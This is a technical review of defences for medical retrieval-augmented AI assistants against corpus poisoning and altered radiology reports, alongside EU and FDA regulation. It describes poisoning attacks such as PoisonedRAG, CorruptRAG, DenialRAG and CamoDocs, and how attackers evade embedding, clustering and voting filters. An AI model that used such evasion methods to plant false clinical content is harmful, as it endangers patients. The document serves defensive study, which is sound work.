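*Article 15* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, which does not include a retrieval corpus. A poisoned passage still becomes an input when the system retrieves it, so the article probably covers corpus poisoning under its other provisions. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports this reading because it applies the cybersecurity requirement in the original proposal to the whole AI system.

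These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing a retrieval corpus would count as a significant change.

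The duties could also narrow for medical devices. The regulation lets the Commission limit Article 15 where device law already gives equal protection. A separate European Commission proposal (2025) would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Article 15 does not apply directly to products in that section.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in February 2026, recommends what manufacturers should document when they seek permission to sell a device. The recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes.

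The FDA's more specific guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency lists the final version among its planned documents. The security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber advises manufacturers to address data poisoning and prompt injection in their submissions, but notes that the draft's proposals are not current requirements. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that reviewers are already asking dramatically more cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning.

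Manufacturers can also submit a plan for future changes with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that approved devices can then change within the plan without a new submission, provided they remain safe and effective. A manufacturer might use such a plan to describe how it will check new corpus documents, although Patil and colleagues caution that the guidance does not yet fully address generative models.

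Many clinical assistants may fall outside these rules. Federal law exempts decision-support software that does not analyse medical images and that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Patil and colleagues note that developers design many language-model tools to qualify for this exemption. A system that retrieves X-rays and their reports would not qualify if it analyses the images, but a text-only guideline assistant might. The hospital would then have to decide which checks to require.

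## Checks on the passages that were retrieved

A check after retrieval examines only the five or ten passages retrieved for one question rather than the whole corpus, but it has to finish while the doctor waits. It can also use the question and the other passages that might answer it, which nobody had when a passage was admitted to the corpus.

The methods below look for differences between poisoned and genuine text, and none of them checks whether a medical claim is true. Each assumes that poisoned text differs in a particular way: it has an unusual embedding, it drops in the search ranking when split into pieces, it resembles other poisoned text, or it makes up a minority of the retrieved passages. An attacker who can make that assumption false can usually evade the method.

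### Poison with an unusual embedding

Xian and colleagues' detector uses the same geometry as their attack. A poisoned passage containing a copied question is much closer to the doctor's question than most genuine passages are, so it lies in a direction in which genuine passages seldom vary.

They designed the detector for a provider that screens web documents before adding them to its corpus, but an operator could calculate the same score for retrieved passages. Either way, the operator needs an anchor set of clean documents related to the questions it wants to protect. The detector has four steps:

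1. Embed the anchor documents and calculate their mean *μ* and covariance *S*, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction.
2. Blend *S* with an equal spread in all directions, because estimates of *S* are unstable when embeddings contain hundreds of numbers: Σ = (1 − *β*)*S* + *β*(Tr(*S*)/*d*)*I*. Here Tr(*S*)/*d* is the average variance across the *d* numbers, *I* is the identity matrix, and *β* sets the strength of the blend.
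3. Score each new embedding *x* by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean: *s*(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).
4. Flag any document that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchor documents.

As a toy example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and clean documents have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. Two new documents each lie 2 units from the mean, one along each axis. Their ordinary distances from the mean are equal, but their scores without blending are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. With *β* = 0.2, the scores become about 1.1 and 6.4. Too much blending hides the difference, and detection in the study fell slightly as *β* rose, from 99% to between 95% and 98%.

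Xian and colleagues report detection rates above 98% for their new detector on the medical corpora. It also caught more than 95% of the documents from PoisonedRAG. A simpler check on the length of each embedding caught fewer than half of the poisoned documents with MedCPT and SPECTER. With Contriever, which gives longer documents longer embeddings, the simpler check did about as well as the new detector.

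The paper's text gives no false-alarm rate, but the cut-off implies one, because 5% of the anchor documents score above it by design. If genuine passages did so at the same rate, independently of one another, a question that retrieved ten sound passages would have at least one flagged about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The detector would also flag 100,000 abstracts in a corpus of 2 million. The actual number would probably be higher, because many abstracts would cover topics missing from the anchor set.

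The high detection rates also come from documents that copied a question. A forged guideline revision written in ordinary prose might have nearly the same embedding as a genuine one. The detector may also work less well when genuine passages fit the question closely, because their embeddings are then closer to those of the poisoned passages.

### Poison that loses its rank when a document is divided

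*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) changes how the retriever scores documents. RAGPart draws on how developers train some retrievers. They trained Contriever, for example, to give a random excerpt an embedding similar to that of the whole document. A genuine document should therefore keep its rank when represented by only some of its parts, while a document that ranks highly because of a few planted words may drop.

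RAGPart works in this way:

1. Split every document into *N* fragments and embed each one.
2. Average the embeddings of every possible set of *k* fragments, which gives each document several alternative embeddings.
3. Search each set of alternatives separately for the question.
4. Keep the documents that appear most often across the results.

With five fragments in sets of three, each document has ten alternative embeddings. If an attacker has poisoned two of the five fragments, six of the ten sets contain one poisoned fragment, three contain both and one contains neither. If one poisoned fragment is too weak to dominate an average, the document ranks high in only three of the ten searches. Joining the fragments' text before embedding it would be less safe, because a single poisoned fragment might then be enough to make the document rank high, and nine of the ten sets contain at least one.

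The result in this example may not always hold. A real poisoned document may dominate an average on its own, and one that appears in only a few searches can still make the final list if it has little competition.

RAGMask checks the top-ranked documents for each question. It hides a short stretch of a document, embeds the rest and measures how far the similarity to the question falls. If the fall exceeds a set tolerance, RAGMask deletes that stretch. After testing every stretch, it ranks the cleaned documents again. If an attacker has copied the question into a document, the copied text should stand out because the document's rank depends on it.

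Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on 512 questions from Natural Questions, a general collection, and from FiQA, a financial one. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned document, whatever any model answered. The table shows results on Natural Questions when the attacker copied the question into an irrelevant document. "Relevant" is the share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

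| Retriever | Relevant: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Poison: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 78% | 3% | 4% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 68% | 0% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 73% | 0% | 9% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 63% | 2% | 4% |

Both methods removed nearly all of this poison but also made clean retrieval much worse. On average, it fell by 25 percentage points with RAGPart and 13 with RAGMask, although the researchers describe the loss as minimal. With ANCE, RAGPart left more than four in five questions without any relevant document. A doctor who got no guideline for most questions would soon stop using the assistant.

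RAGMask's two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the clean results used one-token masks and the attack results used ten-token masks. A separate test on FiQA used ten-token masks for both. With a strict tolerance, a fluent attack written by a language model succeeded 7% of the time instead of 95%, but clean retrieval fell from 74% to 66%. A looser tolerance left clean retrieval at 74%, but the attack succeeded 49% of the time. This trade-off makes sense because the words that most affect a genuine passage's rank, such as "anticoagulant" and "embolism", are also the ones RAGMask is most likely to delete.

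Both methods target documents that would not rank high without the planted words. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that neither can stop a false statement that is already relevant to the question, such as a claim that Berlin is the capital of France. The same is true of a false recommendation on anticoagulants for embolism, because each of its fragments is relevant, and so is the text that remains after masking.

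### Poisoned passages that resemble one another

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually repeats the same false answer, which makes the passages similar. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, measured this with three attacks on three general datasets. In 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to one another on average than to the genuine ones. GuardRAG looks for such groups:

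1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five.
2. Drop near-copies, defined as pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and keep the higher-ranked passage of each pair.
3. Find each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances and set a threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them.
4. Merge the closest passages into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until the average distance between groups exceeds the threshold.
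5. Score every group of three or more, then remove the one with the highest score.

The score multiplies three quantities:

cos(question, group centre) × log(group size + 1) × 1 / (average distance to centre)

It is highest for a large, tight group close to the question. In one printed example, five poisoned passages claim that the footballer Peter Schmeichel was voted the world's best defender, when he was voted best goalkeeper. Their nearest neighbours were 0.32 to 0.36 away, while those of the other five passages were 0.61 to 0.95 away. The threshold was 0.49, so the five false passages formed a group and GuardRAG removed them.

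GuardRAG also sets a limit of 0.702 on the threshold, based on typical distances between clean passages. If the threshold exceeds this limit, GuardRAG forms no groups and keeps every passage.

With five poisoned passages per question, the attacks succeeded against GuardRAG between 1% and 16% of the time, depending on the attack and dataset. These are averages across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 2. When the attacker split the five passages into two different groups, the success rate was 6%, compared with 76% without a defence. When the attacker could see how GuardRAG responded and choose passages accordingly, the rate was 23%.

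Jiao and colleagues state two limits. A few poisoned passages may not form a recognisable group, and genuine passages that agree closely may look like a coordinated attack.

The first limit makes GuardRAG poorly suited to some of the strongest attacks. It considers only groups of at least three passages, while CorruptRAG and DenialRAG each plant one. GuardRAG could remove that passage only by grouping it with genuine ones, which it would then remove too.

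The researchers measured the second limit by changing the clean passages. Accuracy was 90% with ordinary retrieval and stayed at 90% when they added near-copies of correct passages, because GuardRAG drops near-copies before it forms groups. When the correct passages paraphrased each other, accuracy was 72%, and GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 passages per question as a suspicious group. The researchers don't report accuracy on clean passages without GuardRAG, so it is unclear how much accuracy GuardRAG loses in ordinary use.

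Such mistakes are likely because GuardRAG has no minimum score for removal. Whenever passages form groups of three or more, it removes the highest-scoring group. In another printed example, about the county that contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, five false and four true passages formed one group. GuardRAG removed all nine and left only an advertisement for flats. The model still named the right county, presumably from its training, but it could not have recalled a recommendation issued after its training ended.

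The two limits could also combine. If the retriever returns three genuine passages that recommend the same anticoagulant in similar words, along with one forged revision, GuardRAG might remove the genuine passages and leave the forgery. Jiao and colleagues did not test this case, but a single planted passage could cause it in a corpus where many documents repeat the same guideline.

TrustRAG, an earlier defence, also removes unusually tight groups of passages. It then has the language model compare the remaining passages with its own knowledge and discards those that conflict. TrustRAG is a borderline input-stage defence because this second step relies on the model whose answer it is meant to protect. RAGPart, RAGMask, GuardRAG and the detector by Xian and colleagues use only embedding models to decide what to keep.

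In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about fictional events, whose answers the model cannot already know. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. They report that the loss was not specific to TrustRAG's default threshold for tight groups. Accuracy could fall in the same way on questions about an embolism guideline newer than the model's training data.

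### Poisoned passages as a minority

RobustRAG lets the model read every retrieved passage but limits the influence of each one. It divides the passages into groups, in the simplest case one passage per group, has the model answer the question separately from each group, and combines the answers by voting. Because the model reads the poison before voting can remove its effect, RobustRAG is also a borderline case of an input-stage defense.

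Suppose the model reads ten passages separately to decide which anticoagulant the woman with the embolism should have. Four support the right drug, three are poisoned and support another, and three do not answer the question. The right drug wins by 4 votes to 3. If the attacker replaces one of the four correct passages with a poisoned one, the wrong drug wins by 4 to 3. This happens even though fewer than half of the ten passages are poisoned, because those that do not answer the question are not counted.

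The same arithmetic gives a certificate of robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the outcome. Let *R* be the number of votes for the right answer before the attack, and *W* the number for its strongest rival. An attacker who replaces *t* passages can at worst take *t* votes from the right answer and give *t* to the rival. The right answer still wins if

*R* − *t* > *W* + *t*, or *t* < (*R* − *W*) / 2

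If the three poisoned passages in the example replaced sound ones, the vote before the attack was 7 to 0. The certificate would then cover any attack that replaced up to three passages, however persuasive the replacements were. This is a stronger assurance than an experimental success rate because it also covers attacks not yet invented.

The certificate applies only if the attacker stays within the limit, and it does not guarantee that the answer was right before the attack. If seven passages repeat an outdated recommendation, the certificate protects that answer as well as it would a correct one. It also does not protect against an altered CT report that the software adds to the prompt for every vote.

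Attackers can exceed the limit with very little poison. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question, which together made up 0.01% to 0.04% of each corpus. Poisoned documents then filled at least half of the retrieved places, and RobustRAG was ineffective. A vote depends on the share of poison among the retrieved passages, which can be large even when its share of the corpus is tiny.

In their comparison, Jiao and colleagues also tested each system near the limit, giving it ten passages, three or five of them poisoned with texts from PoisonedRAG. The table gives attack success rates, averaged here over the three datasets.

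| Model and number of poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, three | 71% | 28% | 6% |
| Llama 2 13B, five | 81% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, three | 25% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, five | 31% | 33% | 3% |

With Llama 2, voting helped a great deal against three poisoned passages but very little against five, when half of the passages were false. With GPT-4o, it did not help at all, and the paper does not explain why. The conditions suited GuardRAG because it is designed to detect groups of similar passages, and the attacks used three or five of them.

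Voting has other drawbacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that it works only if each relevant passage can answer the question alone and the retriever finds enough of them. A clinical answer may need one chunk that lists the categories of embolism and another that gives the treatment for each, so a model that reads them separately can't answer in full. The method also runs the model several times per question. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, RobustRAG took 12.0 seconds and used 1,476 tokens per question, compared with 7.7 seconds and 408 tokens for GuardRAG.

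### Defences against a single planted passage

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against attacks that plant one passage among the five retrieved. Paraphrasing rewords the question before retrieval, InstructRAG prompts the model to be sceptical of what it reads, and AstuteRAG has the model consult its own knowledge. The other two were TrustRAG and RobustRAG. The table averages the published success rates over three general datasets and six models: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

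| Defence | PoisonedRAG, one passage | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 74% | 76% |
| Paraphrasing | 49% | 71% | 67% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 61% | 44% |
| InstructRAG | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 20% | 18% |

TrustRAG barely affected PoisonedRAG, as expected when there is only one false passage and no others to group it with. It worked better against DenialRAG's flat denials than against CorruptRAG's invented updates. On GPT-5.2 with TrustRAG, CorruptRAG still succeeded 69 to 74% of the time and DenialRAG 33 to 55%.

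The averages for AstuteRAG hide an even larger difference between models. DenialRAG succeeded 8% of the time on GPT-5.2 but 75 to 86% of the time on Mistral-7B. A hospital could therefore lose most of the protection just by changing its model.

RobustRAG did best because one false passage out of five is well within its limit. It failed most often on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two passages. DenialRAG succeeded there 31% of the time on average, compared with 14% and 10% on the other two datasets. This fits the objection that voting requires passages that can each answer the question alone.

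The study does not report clean accuracy for any of the five defences. A system that refused to answer every question would have an attack success rate of zero, so attack success rates alone cannot show which defence a hospital should choose.

Jung and colleagues designed their attack, CamoDocs, to defeat filters that look for copied questions or tightly grouped embeddings. Its documents do not copy the question, and their embeddings are more scattered. Averaged across the defences tested, its success rate on HotpotQA was 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Those defences did not include GuardRAG or the detector by Xian and colleagues.

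In the same study, a simple filter that rejected passages containing nearly the whole question, in roughly the same order, cut the success rate of the older attacks to below 12% with little effect on clean accuracy. The word filter that Sung and colleagues tried did far more damage on NFCorpus, where queries are very short. Such filters therefore suit full questions better than the two or three keywords a hurried doctor might type. The simple filter will not stop CamoDocs, but it takes little effort to run and makes the attacker do more work.

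### How well these assumptions fit medicine

This section reports results on medical texts only for the detector by Xian and colleagues. Tests of the other defences used general knowledge, financial questions or fictional events, so their rates may not carry over to clinical questions. Features of medical evidence also make several of the defences' assumptions doubtful.

Many clinical questions have only one decisive source. If one guideline passage answers the question and the other nine do not, the vote is 1 to 0. The formula then gives *t* < 0.5, so the certificate does not cover even one poisoned passage. Retrieving more passages helps only if they contain independent support. Ten articles that cite the same guideline would raise the vote, but if the guideline were wrong, all ten would be wrong too.

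Such repetition is also a problem for GuardRAG. Hospital protocols, review articles and patient leaflets often restate national guidance in slightly different words, which makes them similar to the paraphrased passages associated with an accuracy of 72%. Passages supporting a well-established treatment may therefore look more like a coordinated attack than passages supporting a less established one.

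Genuine sources sometimes disagree, perhaps because two guideline bodies weighed the same trials differently. Voting returns the more common recommendation and hides the other. A close vote, such as 4 to 3, is a poor basis for choosing a drug, so the software could instead show the doctor both positions and their sources, although this would make the assistant slower to use.

A new guideline is the hardest case for these checks because few passages support it at first. Suppose six retrieved passages recommend the older treatment for embolism, one comes from the 2026 guideline, and three don't mention either treatment. A vote favours the older treatment by 6 to 1. TrustRAG might discard the new passage because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. GuardRAG might remove the six older passages as a suspicious group, which would give the right answer, but it would do the same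 if the 2026 passage were forged.

The software can settle that case by using the passages' provenance, but not from their text alone. It could exempt signed guidelines from these filters and give them precedence over any number of unsigned passages. The filters would still be useful for the wider literature, where no signed source answers the question and a wrongly removed passage usually matters less.

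## Checks on a single patient's report

Voting works only when several documents answer the same question. The woman with the embolism has one CT scan and one radiologist's report of it, so there is no other report to check a false line against. Her doctors may have copied the conclusion into their own notes, but those copies are not independent evidence.

A hospital can check whether anyone changed the report after the radiologist finished it. It can also compare parts of the report with each other, or with the patient's summary, earlier reports and scan.

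### Signatures and edit logs

A digital signature can protect a report as it protects a guideline. The reporting system signs the text when the radiologist finalises it, and the hospital's software verifies the signature before passing the report to a model. If someone has since changed "mild" to "severe" or deleted the line about the clots, verification fails, even if the forger made the findings and impression agree. A hash without a signature is weaker, because an intruder who can edit the report may also be able to replace the stored hash.

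The signature should also cover the patient's identity, the scan number and the report's version. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute another patient's genuine report, or an earlier version that the radiologist later corrected, and the signature would still be valid.

Checking a signature does not reveal changes made before signing. A radiologist may sign a report without noticing a dictation error or a line that someone altered in the draft, and an intruder with access to the radiologist's account can sign any report. The signature does not cover a patient-friendly summary that a model writes later. A hospital can check signatures on another hospital's reports only if both accept the same signing scheme. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows signatures in image files, but support for them is optional.

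An edit log records who changed a report and when, so it can show whether a change came from the reporting radiologist or from an account with no reason to open the report. The hospital should store the log where people who can edit reports cannot edit it. Patil and colleagues recommend audit logs and regular quality sampling for tools that draft clinical notes. RSNA's *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* recommends multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring. These measures make stolen passwords harder to use and intruders easier to notice, but they do not show whether a particular report is genuine.

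### What each comparison can detect

**Impression and findings.** If someone deletes the clots from the woman's impression, the findings still describe them. Accidental errors can create similar contradictions. In the preprint *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a newborn's brain ultrasound report whose findings placed a calcified blood vessel in the right thalamus and whose impression placed it in the left. The contradiction shows that one of the two is wrong, but not which one.

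Both parts of the newborn's report describe the vessel as unchanged since the previous scan, so the earlier report might show which side it is on. Comparing reports is useful for facts that should stay the same, such as the side of an old nodule or the absence of a surgically removed organ. It is much less useful for a new embolism, which no earlier report would mention.

A hospital could check a patient's summary with the method that Paschali and colleagues used to grade summaries. The checker needs the full report because, if the impression omits the clots, a summary that also omits them will still match it. A strict check would also flag many summaries unaffected by an attack, since even the better models often leave out severity or location.

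If an attack has added a false finding that the findings, impression and summary all repeat, only comparing the report with the image can expose it. However, vision-language models read chest X-rays poorly and often follow false text, even when prompted to distrust it.

Errors about left and right may be easier to check. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study of 898 reports that a commercial tool had flagged for such errors, only 36% of them correctly. A generative AI prototype called ATARI was 97.4% accurate when it used the text and 98.3% accurate when it also used the images. The images may have added so little because the text already revealed most of these errors. The study provides no evidence about errors that the commercial tool missed.

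The table shows which alterations each check could detect. "Possible" means that the necessary evidence is there, not that a model would notice it.

| Alteration | Signature | Impression and findings | Summary and full report | Earlier reports | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression changed after signing | Yes | Possible | Possible | Sometimes | Possible |
| Findings and impression changed to match after signing | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Possible |
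| Findings and impression changed to match before signing | No | No | No | Sometimes | Possible |
| Another patient's signed report inserted | If it covers identity | No | No | Sometimes | Possible |
| False summary of a genuine report | No | No | Possible | Sometimes | Possible |

A forger who makes the findings and impression agree therefore defeats every check that uses only the current report's text, apart from the signature.

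### How well models find planted errors

Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to an attack on the impression in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*. They collected 30,633 cancer scan reports from hospitals in Oxford and altered only the conclusions. Software swapped left and right, changed the site or severity, replaced a conclusion reporting disease with one reporting none (or the reverse), or inserted a conclusion from another report. The test set contained 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered versions.

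A small, 15-million-parameter model trained on the hospitals' own reports caught 94.7% of the altered versions and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the originals. Llama 3.3 70B, given only a prompt, caught 84.6% and wrongly flagged 14.2%. After further training on the task, Llama matched the small model's overall accuracy.

The small model had an advantage because the same software produced the errors in its training and test data. When Warr and colleagues left certain pairs of severity words out of the training errors, the model's detection of changes involving those words fell by 1.5 to 24.5 percentage points. A forger could choose wording that the training did not cover.

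The prompted models were sensitive to details that should not matter. Reversing the order of the two possible answers in the prompt raised Gemma 3's false-alarm rate from 16.3% to 71.1%. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact prompt it planned to use.

Warr and colleagues also found seven reports with real errors that doctors had later documented. Their best small model caught the four that confused left and right, but neither it nor Llama caught the one with a missing negation, the type of error that turns "no embolism" into "embolism". A single case shows little about how often models would miss this type of error.

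In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four altered versions of each of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the altered reports and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. GPT-4.1 caught 81.7% of anatomical mislabelling errors in CT reports but only 49.0% in MRI reports. If a report mentions the side of a lesion only once and that side is changed, nothing else in the text contradicts the change.

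The researchers conclude that the models missed most clinically consequential errors, but this is true only if a model had to name the type of error to be counted as catching it. They included no unaltered reports, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* included only 20 unaltered reports, so each false alarm would raise the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points. Its altered reports contained a median of four errors each, whereas an intruder may need to insert only one.

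### How well models find accidental errors

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on errors that radiologists had made and later corrected. DeepSeek-R1 did best, catching 89% of errors in the main test. In a smaller set, it caught 83% of errors and wrongly flagged 3% of clean reports, while senior radiologists caught 78% and wrongly flagged 0%. On English reports with planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 caught 94%, which may mean that planted errors are easier to find, though the language also differed.

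DeepSeek-R1's lead may be partly due to how the researchers built the list of correct answers. They used basic language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest errors, which a senior radiologist then accepted or rejected. An error that only another model could find was therefore less likely to be on the list.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital, 4.6% of which contained errors. The researchers first compared Qwen3, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 10,000 of the reports, and chose Qwen3 for its accuracy of 96%. A checker that flagged no errors would have scored about 95% if errors were as common in that sample as in the full set.

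Qwen3's results on the full set were much better. It caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. It was less precise on contradictions between findings and impression, where 75% of its labels were correct. The researchers excluded emergency scans, so a report like the embolism patient's would not have been in the test.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in 2025, tested error detection on 1,000 American hospital reports that doctors had not marked as erroneous. With one prompt, OpenAI's o3 raised 191 alarms, of which 12 were real errors. In a three-step system, a cheaper model extracted the findings and impression, o3 looked for errors, and o3 then checked the possible errors it had found. This system raised 88 alarms, of which 14 were real errors.

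Many of the false alarms arose because the model interpreted words too literally. One report described no masses in the pelvis but cancer in the pelvic bones, and the model flagged this as a contradiction, although the first statement was about the pelvic cavity. The final step removed that alarm. Its instructions were to accept only errors so obvious that every trained radiologist would agree on them, but that standard would also help a subtle alteration go undetected.

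The table compares the main results. Zhou and colleagues counted individual errors, while the others counted reports.

| Study | Errors | Checker | Caught | Clean reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warr and colleagues | Planted | Small trained model | 94.7% | 5.8% |
| Warr and colleagues | Planted | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.6% | 14.2% |
| Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues | Planted | GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | Not tested |
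| Zhou and colleagues | Planted | DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accidental | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Accidental | Qwen3 | 99% | About 0.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Accidental | o3, three steps | Unknown | About 7.5% |

The last two false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results. The sensitivity of Kim and colleagues' check is unknown because reviewers examined only the flagged reports. According to the preprint, the reviewers also counted an error as real only if the images confirmed it, so the true share of correct alarms may be higher.

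The studies also define errors differently. Kim and colleagues confirmed 14 errors in 1,000 reports. *RadCLARE*, a checker trained on 1.4 million reports, caught 437 of the 506 errors that experts found in its 1,000 Chinese test reports. A hospital cannot compare the share of alarms that were real errors between such studies without knowing what each one counted as an error.

These results probably overstate how well the checkers would detect a careful forger, who can remove the contradictions they look for. Zhou and colleagues excluded errors that needed the image to confirm, Wang and colleagues counted only errors visible in the text, and Warr and colleagues always left the findings unchanged. None of the studies tested forgers who tried to evade the checker. No one appears to have published a test of models newer than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

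### Why most alarms would be false

Altered reports, like false documents in a corpus, are probably so rare that even an accurate checker would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 100,000 reports have been altered, and a checker has 90% sensitivity (it catches 90% of altered reports) and 95% specificity (it correctly passes 95% of genuine ones). Then:

real alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

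false alarms = 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

For half of the alarms to be real, the checker could wrongly flag only about 90 of the 99,900 genuine reports, which requires a specificity of 99.91%. No checker in the table reached that specificity.

In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of calculation for ordinary errors. They assume 75% sensitivity and 91% specificity. With those values, about 15% of alarms would be real if 2% of reports contained errors, and fewer than 1% would be real if only 0.1% of reports did.

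Real hospital reports also contain accidental errors, which a checker should flag, but they make tampering harder to find. With Qwen3's rates and the 4.6% error rate in Wang and colleagues' study, 100,000 reports that included 100 altered ones would produce roughly 5,100 alarms. About 4,550 would be accidental errors, 480 false alarms and 99 alterations. Finding the accidental errors would be a good enough reason to run the checker, but only about 2% of alarms would come from altered reports.

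The figure of 99 depends on the forgers leaving contradictions. If they change the findings and impression to match each other, and the result reads like a genuine report, a text checker should flag it no more often than it flags genuine reports. In the example with 95% specificity, it would catch about five of the 100 altered reports instead of 90.

### What reviewers should do with alarms

At one minute per alarm, reviewing the 5,085 alarms in the first example would take about 85 hours. Kim and colleagues value a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute, so the review would cost about $24,100, or $268 for each altered report caught. A large hospital could probably afford this. But one minute is enough to compare two passages, not to reread a CT scan. Reviewers who see 55 false alarms for each real one may also start to dismiss alarms without looking.

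The software should therefore not withhold every flagged report from the doctor, because that would delay care for about 55 patients with genuine reports for each altered report caught. It could instead show the doctor the conflicting passages and a link to the scan. In the woman's case, the doctor could then see that the findings described clots but the impression did not, and call the radiologist.

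A failed signature check justifies a stronger response. If the system signs and verifies the text in the same format, genuine reports should rarely fail, so the software could withhold any report that fails until the radiology department confirms it.

Hospitals can also reduce alarms by flagging only changes in severity, side or certainty, which are dangerous and easy to define. This works poorly if software only looks for conflicting words in the findings and impression. Warr and colleagues tested a keyword rule for side, site and severity that caught 52.9% of swapped sides and 41.8% of changed severities. It wrongly flagged 10.7% of original reports, more than their small trained model did. A single report can correctly describe a mild abnormality on the left and a severe one on the right, so the same words often appear in both sections but refer to different findings.

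Such a rule should work better if it compares the signed report with a later version, because any difference must come from an edit. Suppose radiologists amend 1% of reports after signing, and all 100 alterations also happen after signing. Reviewers who checked every edited report would examine about 1,100, of which 9% would be altered. They would not need a language model to find the edited reports. Flagging only changes in severity, side or certainty would reduce the number to check, but it would miss the deletion of the clots from the woman's impression. The rule should therefore flag removed conclusions as well.
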